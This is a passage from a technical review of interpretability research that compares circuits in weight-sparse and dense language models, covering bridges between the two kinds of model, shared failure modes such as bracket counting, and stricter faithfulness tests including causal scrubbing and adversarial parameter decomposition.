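Pruning a dense model can give circuits that are too large or that misdescribe the model. Researchers can instead find the circuit in a sparse model and apply it to the dense one, but this works only if both models do the task in the same way. Gao and colleagues used sparse models to change a dense model's answers on two tasks, and found a weakness that both kinds of model share. Other researchers compared circuits part by part and found that only some parts match.

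### Training a sparse model alongside a dense one

Separately trained models use their channels for different things, so activations from one can't be used directly in another. Gao and colleagues start with a finished dense model and train a new weight-sparse model to go with it, adding a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP layer to translate between the two models' activations. Each bridge has an encoder, which maps the dense model's residual stream at that point to the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

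The decoder is linear, so each sparse channel adds a fixed pattern to the dense channels in proportion to its activation. The encoder is also linear, except that it sets all but its largest outputs to zero. A bridge therefore resembles a sparse autoencoder whose features are the channels of a working model.

Training adds three terms to the sparse model's usual pretraining loss. Let dᵢ and sᵢ be the dense and sparse residual streams at location i, fᵢ the encoder and gᵢ the decoder. The reconstruction loss is

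sum over i of [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

NMSE, the normalised mean squared error, measures the translation error relative to the size of the activations. This term rewards accurate translation in both directions.

The other two terms test whether each model can take over from the other partway through:

sum over i of KL(y, Sᵢ(fᵢ(dᵢ)))

sum over i of KL(y, Dᵢ(gᵢ(sᵢ)))

Here y is the dense model's normal output, Sᵢ runs the sparse model from location i onwards, and Dᵢ does the same for the dense model. For example, the dense model might run its first two layers, after which the encoder translates the result and the sparse model runs its last two layers. Training pushes the final probabilities towards those of the dense model alone.

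A 4-layer model has four attention layers and four MLP layers. Each of these eight layers could come from the sparse or the dense model, which makes 2⁸ = 256 mixtures. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but use only passes that switch between models once. The switch can happen at any of eight bridges and in either direction, which gives 16 passes.

If all three loss terms were zero, the two models would match in their intermediate results as well as their answers. The sparse model couldn't finish counting brackets in layer 2 if the dense model did so only in layer 4, because the encoder would have no count to translate at layer 2. But the losses don't constrain how a layer computes its result, so they could be zero even if the sparse model used one head where the dense model used ten. In practice the losses don't reach zero, and Gao and colleagues don't report how low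 they get.

### Editing a dense model through a sparse one

To test the bridges, Gao and colleagues pruned a bridged sparse model to find a task's circuit. They picked one node that seemed important and had a clear meaning, then worked out what changing it would mean for the dense model. At each token, the edit to the dense activations is

α × (activation on the paired prompt − current activation) × r × (the channel's row in the decoder)

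The steering strength α ranges from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full difference between the prompts). The bridges translate the stream before normalisation, but the edit changes the next layer's normalised input, so r corrects for the difference in scale between the two models' streams.

Suppose a sparse channel is 3 on an opening double quote and −3 on a single one, r is 1, and the decoder row has weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 for three dense channels. Changing a double quote to a single one then changes the sparse channel by −6 and adds −3, 1.2 and −0.6 to the dense channels, so a change in one sparse channel is spread across several dense ones.

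Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks. They used the same four-layer dense model for both and a different four-layer bridged sparse model for each.

| | Quotation marks | Colons |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A double-quoted string that is about to close | Code that ends in `return True` |
| Meaning of the edited channel | Type of the opening quote | Whether the line starts with a word such as `if`, `while` or `except` |
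| Layer that reads the edit | Final attention layer | Final MLP layer |
| Answer the edit should favour | A closing single quote | A colon instead of a new line |
| Effect on the dense model | Steep rise in that answer's probability | Smaller rise |

The quotation-mark result provides evidence about one step in the dense model. The edit enters at the final attention layer, so that layer must be able to use the quote type to choose the answer. The bridged sparse model also uses the quote type at that layer, and its circuit broadly resembles the 12-node circuit for closing strings. In the colon task, Gao and colleagues think they changed only part of the dense model's information about the line.

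Neither edit shows that the dense model uses the same circuit. The dense model might detect the quote type with several heads, or compute it with hundreds of neurons where the sparse model uses two. It might also have a second mechanism for closing strings, which the edit overrides.

Success also follows partly from the training. The KL terms train the decoder to produce states from which the dense model gives its normal answer. If that works for both double-quoted and single-quoted strings, replacing one decoded state with the other must change the answer, whatever circuit the dense model uses. The more interesting result is that a single sparse channel can produce most of the change, which the training doesn't guarantee.

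Adding the difference between the dense model's own activations on the two prompts would probably change the answer too, without a sparse model. Other parts of the sparse circuit are also worth testing. In the circuit for closing strings, for example, the head uses a separate detector channel to locate the opening quote. If the dense model works the same way, suppressing the translated detector should leave it with no clear preference between the two quote types, whereas changing the type signal should make it choose the other one. Gao and colleagues report editing only one channel per task.

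There is little follow-up work. In the abstract on the ICML listing, Gao and colleagues still call their results on dense models preliminary. Drori's code for *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* can train bridges, but his post reports no results from them. A model on Hugging Face, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, connects a two-layer sparse model to Drori's dense story model, but it was released without any analysis of its circuits. Drori's criticism of pruning also applies to bridges, because if pruning produces a wrong explanation of the sparse model, even a perfect bridge would carry that explanation over to the dense one.

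### When the translation creates the match

Bridges resemble an older technique called stitching, which *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) examines in vision models. Stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained map. If the combined network performs well, that counts as evidence that the two original networks represent information similarly. One can train the map either to make the combined network perform well or to reproduce the activations that the later layers normally receive, and bridges are trained to do both.

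Stitching leaves both networks unchanged, so it measures a similarity that already exists, whereas Gao and colleagues train the sparse model so that its intermediate results can be translated into the dense model's. A good fit would show that a sparse model can learn to follow a dense model's intermediate results, but not that sparse models do so when trained alone. The sparse models in the 16-fold comparison of circuit sizes were trained without bridges, so nothing in their training pushed them to work like the dense model.

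A trained map between two models can also account for some of the apparent match between their circuits. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict circuits in a large dense model from those in a smaller one. They scored the small model's attention heads and MLP layers for importance on a task, then multiplied the scores by a trained matrix to get scores for the large model. They trained the matrix so that the large model would keep its normal output when low-scoring components received activations from a corrupted prompt.

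The method worked best when going from the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model to the 3-billion-parameter one. Shao and colleagues measured F across a range of circuit sizes and took the area under the curve. Over six tasks, the area averaged 0.44 for circuits on tasks the matrix hadn't been trained on, compared with 0.38 for attribution in the large model itself and 0.25 for a random matrix. Results were weaker when the models differed more in size and for Qwen-2.5 models.

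They also scrambled the small model's scores to test how well the matrix worked without them. On subtraction, the result fell from 0.49 to the random level of 0.25, so the small model's circuit was essential. On one set of science questions, it fell only from 0.47 to 0.40, so about two thirds of the improvement over the random baseline didn't depend on having the right scores from the small model. The study used dense models and coarse components, but it shows why a successful translation needs controls before it counts as evidence of a shared circuit.

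### Mistakes that both kinds of model make

Gao and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models that were not connected by bridges. Losses on individual tokens correlated strongly between the two kinds of model, about as strongly as between dense models trained from different random seeds.

They rightly offer this correlation as some evidence that the models behave similarly, but it reveals little about the models' circuits. Much of the correlation must come from the text, because the end of a common phrase is easy for any competent model to predict and an arbitrary variable name is hard.

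The bracket-counting circuit provides a better test, because it predicts a specific mistake. The task is to close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. According to Gao and colleagues, the sparse model does this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three residual channels.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these channels into a value that is high on opening brackets. Its queries are nearly zero, so it attends equally to every token and writes the average of this value to another channel.
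3. A head in layer 4 uses that average as its query. This head has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention. When the average is low, the sink takes almost all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. When the average is high enough, the tokens win and the head writes a signal in favour of `]]`.

The model therefore responds to the proportion of opening brackets in the text rather than their number. The table uses invented prompts and assumes that the model outputs `]]` when the proportion is above 0.15.

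| Prompt | Opening brackets | Tokens | Proportion | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` (right) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` (wrong) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |

Both predicted mistakes occurred. A code comment with an unmatched bracket made the sparse model close a flat list with `]]`. A very long nested list made even the unpruned model choose `]`, and this error increased as the activation of the channel that stores the average fell. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues report the comment attack only for the sparse model.

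This is the best evidence so far that a sparse circuit can reveal something about a dense model, because the prediction came from the circuit and could easily have failed. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the weakness isn't peculiar to weight-sparse models, but the result doesn't show that dense models count brackets in the same way. A dense model might lose track of a distant outer bracket, or it might have learned that long lists are usually flat. Any head that spreads its attention evenly will also have a weaker signal in longer text, so several different circuits could share this weakness.

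Varying the length of a nested list and its number of opening brackets separately would help distinguish these explanations. If a dense model averages, doubling both should cause no extra difficulty, but a model that loses track of the distant outer bracket would still fail.

Two models can reach the same answers by different methods. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained two small transformers to add two-digit numbers, one with a penalty on connections between tokens. Both got the sums right. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spread across all positions. In the model with the penalty, each digit of the answer attended first to the digits being added, and then to the carry only when there was one.

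### One model before and after sparse training

The main experiments of Draye and colleagues allow a more direct comparison, since they start with a finished dense model and make its attention sparse. The weights stay dense. In each head, a gate for every pair of tokens opens with probability

σ(q · k)

where q is the query at one token, k is the key at the other, and σ is a sigmoid curve from 0 to 1. A closed gate stops the head from moving any information between those two tokens. Training minimises

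expected number of open gates + λ × (loss − target loss)

and raises λ when the loss is above the target and lowers it when the loss is below. It therefore keeps closing gates for as long as the model can still predict text well enough. An extra term rewards the model for making the same predictions as the original.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
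| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections between tokens that remain | 0.22% | 0.44% |

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked components by how much patching each one changed the logit difference, then added them in that order until they accounted for 90% of the difference. On a task where GPT-2 copies a sequence of letters, the circuit had 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. Across the other tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4–4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4–97 times fewer edges. The training directly penalises edges, which are connections between two tokens in one head, so the reduction in heads is more informative.

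They also checked whether the same heads mattered in the dense and sparse versions. On the Mary-and-John task and the task with years in GPT-2, about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both. The paper doesn't state how many heads this test compared, so the figure is hard to interpret. Picking k of GPT-2's 144 heads at random in each version would give an expected overlap of k/144, which is 7% for 10 heads but 42% for 60.

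The connections remaining in sparse heads had a 5–10% overlap with the same number of the strongest connections in the corresponding dense heads. The baseline overlap, for randomly matched heads, was 2–5%.

Draye and colleagues aim to reorganise the model's computation into something simpler, so they expect the circuits to differ and don't regard the low overlap as a failure. But it is a reason for caution for anyone who wants to explain the original model. This sparse model started with the dense model's weights and was trained to keep its predictions, and its circuits still changed considerably. There is even less reason to expect a weight-sparse model trained from scratch to match the dense model's arrangement.

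A sparse model's circuit may describe a dense model's method correctly even when the two circuits share few heads. Suppose the dense model has four heads that all copy the name in the same way, and sparse training keeps one of them. Only a quarter of the heads overlap, but the sparse circuit leaves out only duplicates. If sparse training instead makes the model switch to a new method, the sparse circuit would be a wrong explanation of the dense model, but the overlap could be the same, so counting shared heads can't distinguish the two cases.

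### Matching parts of separately trained models

Sheng and Fu (2026) made a similar comparison for weight sparsity in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers with 416 million parameters to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They mainly compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero, both after further training by reinforcement learning.

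The two models' circuits overlapped little when compared by groups of connections between components, and the overlap was sometimes close to a random baseline. The overlap was much higher among the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each circuit, but many heads had equal scores, and the high overlap depended on how ties were broken.

For example, suppose each model has three important heads, with none in common, and the same 100 other heads tie for the remaining seven places in the top ten. If ties always go to the lowest-numbered heads, both models get the same seven, so the overlap is 70% even though none of the important heads match. If ties were broken at random, the two models would share about half a head on average. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

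Low overlap is no more conclusive than high overlap, because heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily and two separately trained models could use identical methods in heads with different numbers. This doesn't affect the comparison by Draye and colleagues, whose sparse model inherits its heads from the dense one. Yan and colleagues' sparse weight decomposition also avoids the problem, because it rewrites the dense model's own weights.

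A model can also have several circuits for one task. Sheng and Fu cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found circuits in a language model that each reproduced its behaviour but shared few parts. The overlap between a sparse model's circuit and a dense model's should therefore be compared with a baseline from the dense model alone, such as the overlap between two circuits found by separate searches. If those two share only 20% of their parts, a 20% overlap with the sparse model's circuit doesn't indicate that the sparse model uses a different method.

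## Stricter tests of faithfulness

Mean ablation with a target loss accepts any circuit that gets the answer right, even if the full model computes it differently. Several stricter tests would reject many such circuits, and each could in principle give faithfulness the same meaning in sparse and dense models. The main ones replace activations with values from other inputs, restore some of the nodes that a search removed, or compare a circuit with random circuits.

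### Swapping values that should mean the same thing

Gao and colleagues write that full confidence in their circuits will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing, a method introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The method treats an explanation of a network as a claim about which activations can be replaced with their values on other inputs without changing the network's behaviour. Researchers then make those replacements and check whether the behaviour stays the same.

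Gao and colleagues divide this into two conditions. Values that mean the same thing under an explanation must be interchangeable, and an irrelevant node's value must be replaceable by any value the node takes in the pretraining data. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a neuron is above 2 exactly when a variable holds a string. If the neuron is at 3 on one such prompt and 9 on another, swapping the two values shouldn't affect the model's answers. If it does, how far the neuron is above 2 matters in a way that the explanation leaves out.

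Mean ablation tests only a weaker version of the irrelevance condition and doesn't test interchangeability. Testing interchangeability takes more work, because a mask only identifies which nodes to keep, and a researcher must first interpret what their values mean. Doing this for every circuit would be a lot of work with 20 tasks and several models. An explanation in which no node is irrelevant and no two values are equivalent also passes automatically, because the test replaces nothing. A pass is therefore informative only for an explanation that is much simpler than the network.

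Redwood Research applied the method to a small classifier that checks whether brackets balance, and to a small dense language model doing induction, which means continuing a sequence as it went earlier in the text. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley". According to the notes in *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, the initial explanation of induction recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A refined version, which among other changes let the attention pattern depend on three consecutive tokens instead of one, recovered 86%. The initial explanation was therefore partly right but incomplete, and the test helped to locate what was missing.

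### Nodes with only two values

The experiment in which Gao and colleagues restricted nodes to two values is a way to approximate the interchangeability condition without interpreting each node. They put a step function at every node in the circuit:

output = low if x < (low + high) / 2, otherwise high

To choose starting values for a node, they tried thresholds a quarter, half and three quarters of the way between its lowest and highest activations. For each threshold, they set "low" and "high" to the average activations below and above it, and kept the pair that harmed performance least. The function at first passes every activation through unchanged, then gradually becomes a step function during training.

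Some nodes lose information when they are restricted to two values. Gao and colleagues mention attention keys that grow steadily through the text, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. If such a key rises from 1 to 10 over ten tokens and the two permitted values are 3 and 8, the last five tokens all get the value 8, and the head treats them as equally recent.

This test is more lenient than causal scrubbing because it replaces each activation with a well-chosen constant instead of a random value from the same group. The circuits still passed it on only some tasks. Gao and colleagues conclude that their method shows "some signs of life" on this condition but does not perform well. When a circuit fails, a full explanation has to cover how strongly the node responds as well as when. The circuit may still be right, since a key that tracks position is easy to understand.

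### Replacing irrelevant nodes with random values

Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully meet the irrelevance condition either. A rough calculation suggests why this condition is much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Suppose a search removes 400 nodes, and each node's effect on the logit difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across texts. If every node is fixed at its mean, the total effect is constant. If each node instead takes its value from a different text, the effects vary independently, and their total has a standard deviation of about √400 × 0.1 = 2. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 would then give the wrong answer on about one prompt in ten.

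It is debatable whether a circuit should have to withstand this noise. The noise shows that the remaining nodes respond to the removed ones, a dependence that mean ablation hides. But 400 activations drawn from 400 different texts form a combination that never occurs in practice, so this test can also take the model far from normal operation. Drori, in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, suspects that causal scrubbing is on the right track but possibly too strict.

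The choice of replacement activations can also affect comparisons between models. Zhang's main results show that post-training pruning doesn't shrink circuits in image models. Zhang repeated the size comparison on 20 classes, replacing activations with ones from other images instead of with means. Circuits in the distilled model with 70% of its weights removed were still larger than those in the dense model. With 90% removed, there was no longer a clear difference.

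### Errors that cancel

Replacing irrelevant nodes with random values makes it harder for a circuit to pass by accident, but it is more direct to examine how a search could exploit ablation. When many nodes are ablated together, their effects can cancel. For example, suppose the nodes in a circuit contribute 4 to the logit difference, while outside the circuit node A contributes +3 and node B contributes −3, both measured relative to their means.

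| Nodes removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 |
| A and B | 4 |
| A only | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| B only | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The usual test leaves both nodes out of the circuit because removing them causes no change. Yet each affects the answer nearly as much as the whole circuit does.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, propose a stricter rule. If the nodes outside a circuit are irrelevant, removing any subset of them should leave the output unchanged. Removing only A changes the output, so both A and B must be included in the circuit.

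The rule would also address two of Drori's findings. A circuit for his nonsense pronoun task would fail, because the subsets include removing nothing, and the full model doesn't do that task. The rule also limits how much the normalisation step can amplify the remaining nodes, because putting the removed material back restores the original divisor.

### Random and adversarial subsets

Testing every subset is impossible because even 100 removed nodes have about 10³⁰ subsets. A test can instead sample subsets at random or use an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the most damaging subset.

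Bushnaq and colleagues use both in VPD, short for adversarial parameter decomposition. It splits each weight matrix of a finished model into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one pattern from the layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. A second network estimates the importance g of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. The test then multiplies the piece by a number m, where

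g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece of the weights with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on. Pieces with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on, in any combination, and the model's output should stay the same. Because the method removes pieces of the weights, it doesn't need a replacement value such as the mean activation.

An earlier version of VPD, stochastic parameter decomposition, chose the values of m at random, and its developers tested it mostly on toy models. VPD added the adversary because random choices can miss a problem. Suppose there are 100 cancelling pairs like A and B, but with contributions of +0.3 and −0.3. If every m is a random number between 0 and 1, most of the errors still cancel, and the logit difference typically shifts by about 1.2. An adversary can shift the logit difference by 30 by switching off all the positive nodes and leaving the negative ones on.

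The same example shows why the adversary needs limits. Any large network contains many weak, unstructured effects that cancel in normal use, and an unrestricted adversary could line them up to change almost any answer. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore limit how many steps the adversary can take. When they measure robustness, they also make the adversary use the same setting for each piece across a whole batch of text, so it can't fit the settings to the noise on one input. They consider complete robustness undesirable because a description that included every weak effect would be far longer and hardly more useful.

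### Six pieces or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a dense four-layer model with 67 million parameters. VPD produced about 10,000 pieces that the model ever uses, of which about 205 matter at a typical token. The researchers then searched for the pieces the model needs on particular prompts, counting a piece separately at each token position.

In "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search that tested the circuit only with everything else removed found six pieces, which form two short paths, one that carries the information that a princess is female and one that responds to the verb "lost". A search that also used random subsets and an adversary kept 150.

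| Treatment of the other pieces | Probability of "her" with 6 pieces | Probability of "her" with 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random subsets removed | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial subset removed | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit passed with random subsets but failed completely against the adversary, which needed only four steps. A 14-piece circuit found by a search that used random subsets failed just as badly, so random subsets are a weak safeguard in this model.

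The six pieces match the most influential parts of the two main paths in the larger circuit almost exactly, and they also produce "her" after "The lady lost", so they are not an accidental solution like Drori's nonsense circuit. But they omit the rest of the computation, including whatever keeps the model from choosing other words. Six pieces might be enough to explain where the word "her" comes from, but predicting what happens when part of the model changes would require many more.

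This circuit was 25 times larger when it had to be robust, a bigger factor than the 16-fold difference between sparse and dense models, although the units are different. The robustness requirement may not account for all of the increase, because the search that found the six pieces also penalised each piece about 11 times as heavily, which favours a smaller circuit.

The usual test can be misleading about individual parts, as in a second prompt where the model has to close an angle bracket after `< u , v`. The full model gives the right token a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the first relevant attention layer's output at the last position lowers this to 0.015, so the layer is important. But removing the same pieces from the circuit, with everything outside it switched off, leaves the probability at almost 1, so the usual test would suggest that the layer doesn't matter.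 When an adversary chooses what to switch off, the probability falls to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015.

The decomposition is only moderately robust. On general text, the KL divergence from the full model's output is 0.83 after 20 adversary steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could withstand much more, but there is no agreed number of steps beyond which an attack exploits noise rather than revealing real omissions. The definition of faithfulness here therefore has to include the number of steps, just as it includes the replacement value in ordinary ablation.

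This test could also be applied to circuits of neurons and channels, not just to pieces of weight matrices. The adversary would choose which of the removed nodes to fix at their means and which to leave running. This would be a natural next test for the circuits of Gao and colleagues, in both their sparse and dense models.

### Repairing a damaged model

Zhang tested circuits in dense image models by damaging a model and then restoring the weights inside the circuit. If the circuit contains what the model needs to recognise a class of images, this should bring that ability back.

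Zhang removed 70% of the weights in DeiT-III without any further training, which harmed some classes much more than others. For each of 100 classes, Zhang then restored some of the removed weights inside that class's circuit. A weight counts as inside the circuit if it joins two of the circuit's nodes. The result is

damage undone = (restored − pruned) / (dense − pruned)

where each term is the average log-probability of the right class on its own images. For example, if this is −0.2 in the dense model, −1.2 after pruning and −0.3 after the repair, the repair has undone 90% of the damage.

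As controls, Zhang restored the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random sets of nodes. As another control, Zhang used weights from outside the circuit with a similar mix of layers and pruning scores, which determine which weights get removed.

| Weights restored | Damage undone, summed over classes |
|---|---|
| The class's own circuit, after pruning with Wanda | 93% |
| The class's own circuit, after pruning by absolute value | 81% |
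| Any of the controls | At most 42% |

The class's own circuit beat each control in at least 98 of the 100 classes. When Zhang matched the numbers of weights exactly in every layer and range of pruning scores, the gap was even larger for Wanda, at 94% against 8%. In a second model, DeiT-B, the class's own circuit undid 80% of the damage, compared with at most 37% for other classes' circuits.

Restoring weights chosen by how important they seemed for the class was a harder comparison, but the best of five such methods undid only about 65% of the damage. Some gradient-based choices made the model predict the class for images of other things, which Zhang didn't count as a repair. Restoring the class's own circuit didn't cause this.

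This is good evidence that a mask search with mean ablation can find parts that a dense network really uses. The repair test doesn't fix any activations at their means, so the circuits can't pass it just because they were fitted to mean ablation. Zhang's search also had safeguards that the original procedure lacks, including a limit on normalisation and a target based on the model's own decisions.

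The test is less informative about a circuit's size and method. A circuit could include many useless nodes and still repair the damage, and a successful repair doesn't show that a description of what the circuit does is correct. Zhang ran the test only on dense circuits. One could adapt it to a weight-sparse language model by removing some of the model's remaining weights, then restoring those that belong to a task's circuit.

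### Statistical tests

Zhang's controls show how much better a circuit does than an arbitrary choice of weights. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned comparisons of this kind into formal tests. They also defined three properties that an ideal circuit should have:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model outperform each other about equally often. With the tolerance they used, the circuit should score higher on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
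- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt has no statistical relationship to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit matters more than removing an edge that the researchers added at random.

The tests covered six published circuits whose nodes were whole attention heads and MLP layers. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, so their correct circuits were known.

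| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Task with years, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges, so the failures don't mean that the circuits are arbitrary. However, Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the circuit for years and about a fifth from the Mary-and-John circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Published circuits for dense models can therefore be larger than necessary simply because nobody trimmed them.

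The equivalence test is both too strict and too lenient because it ignores the size of the differences. A circuit fails if it scores 0.001 below the model on every prompt, but passes if it scores 3 higher on half the prompts and 3 lower on the rest. Gao and colleagues' pruned circuits would probably fail, since the search stops at a loss of 0.15 even when the full model has a lower loss. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless there is enough evidence against it, so using too few prompts could produce a false pass. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

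Their results add to the doubts about necessity tests in dense models. When they replaced activations with those from a similar prompt with key words changed, removing the circuit did more harm than removing the entire model on both GPT-2 tasks. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

### Running one test on both kinds of model

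Nonsense tasks and unseen prompts are simpler controls, and they catch different errors from the adversary. Drori's same-gender prompts exposed circuits that followed the wrong rule, while the six-piece circuit for "her" worked on a new prompt and still failed against the adversary. The studies discussed here have covered the two kinds of model unevenly:

| Test | Weight-sparse models | Dense models |
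|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable values | Gao and colleagues, with two-value nodes | Redwood Research, on two small models |
| Random values for irrelevant nodes | Gao and colleagues, in early experiments | Zhang, on image models |
| Adversarial subsets | None | Bushnaq and colleagues, on one language model |
| Repairing damage | None | Zhang, on two image models |
| Statistical tests | None | Shi and colleagues, on GPT-2 small and smaller models |
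| Nonsense tasks | Drori | None on language models |
| Unseen prompts | Drori | Bushnaq and colleagues, on one new prompt |

None of these studies reports the same strict test on both a weight-sparse and a dense language model with equal pretraining loss. The sparse side of this comparison should be fairly easy to start, because Gao and colleagues have released their sparse models and pruned circuits.

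Using the same settings might not make the comparison fair, because the same disturbance can harm one model more than another. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their means, the dense image model kept 76% of its accuracy, models with 70% of their weights removed kept 50–55%, and those with 90% removed kept 1–2%. The sparse models were pruned after training, and weight-sparse language models may behave differently. But if weight-sparse language models are similarly fragile, a 20-step adversary would be a harsher test for them than for dense models, and their circuits would have to grow more to pass.

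Researchers could check for this by first measuring how much each kind of disturbance harms random circuits in each model. They could also vary the adversary's strength, as Gao and colleagues varied the target loss, and see whether the ratio of circuit sizes stays about the same.
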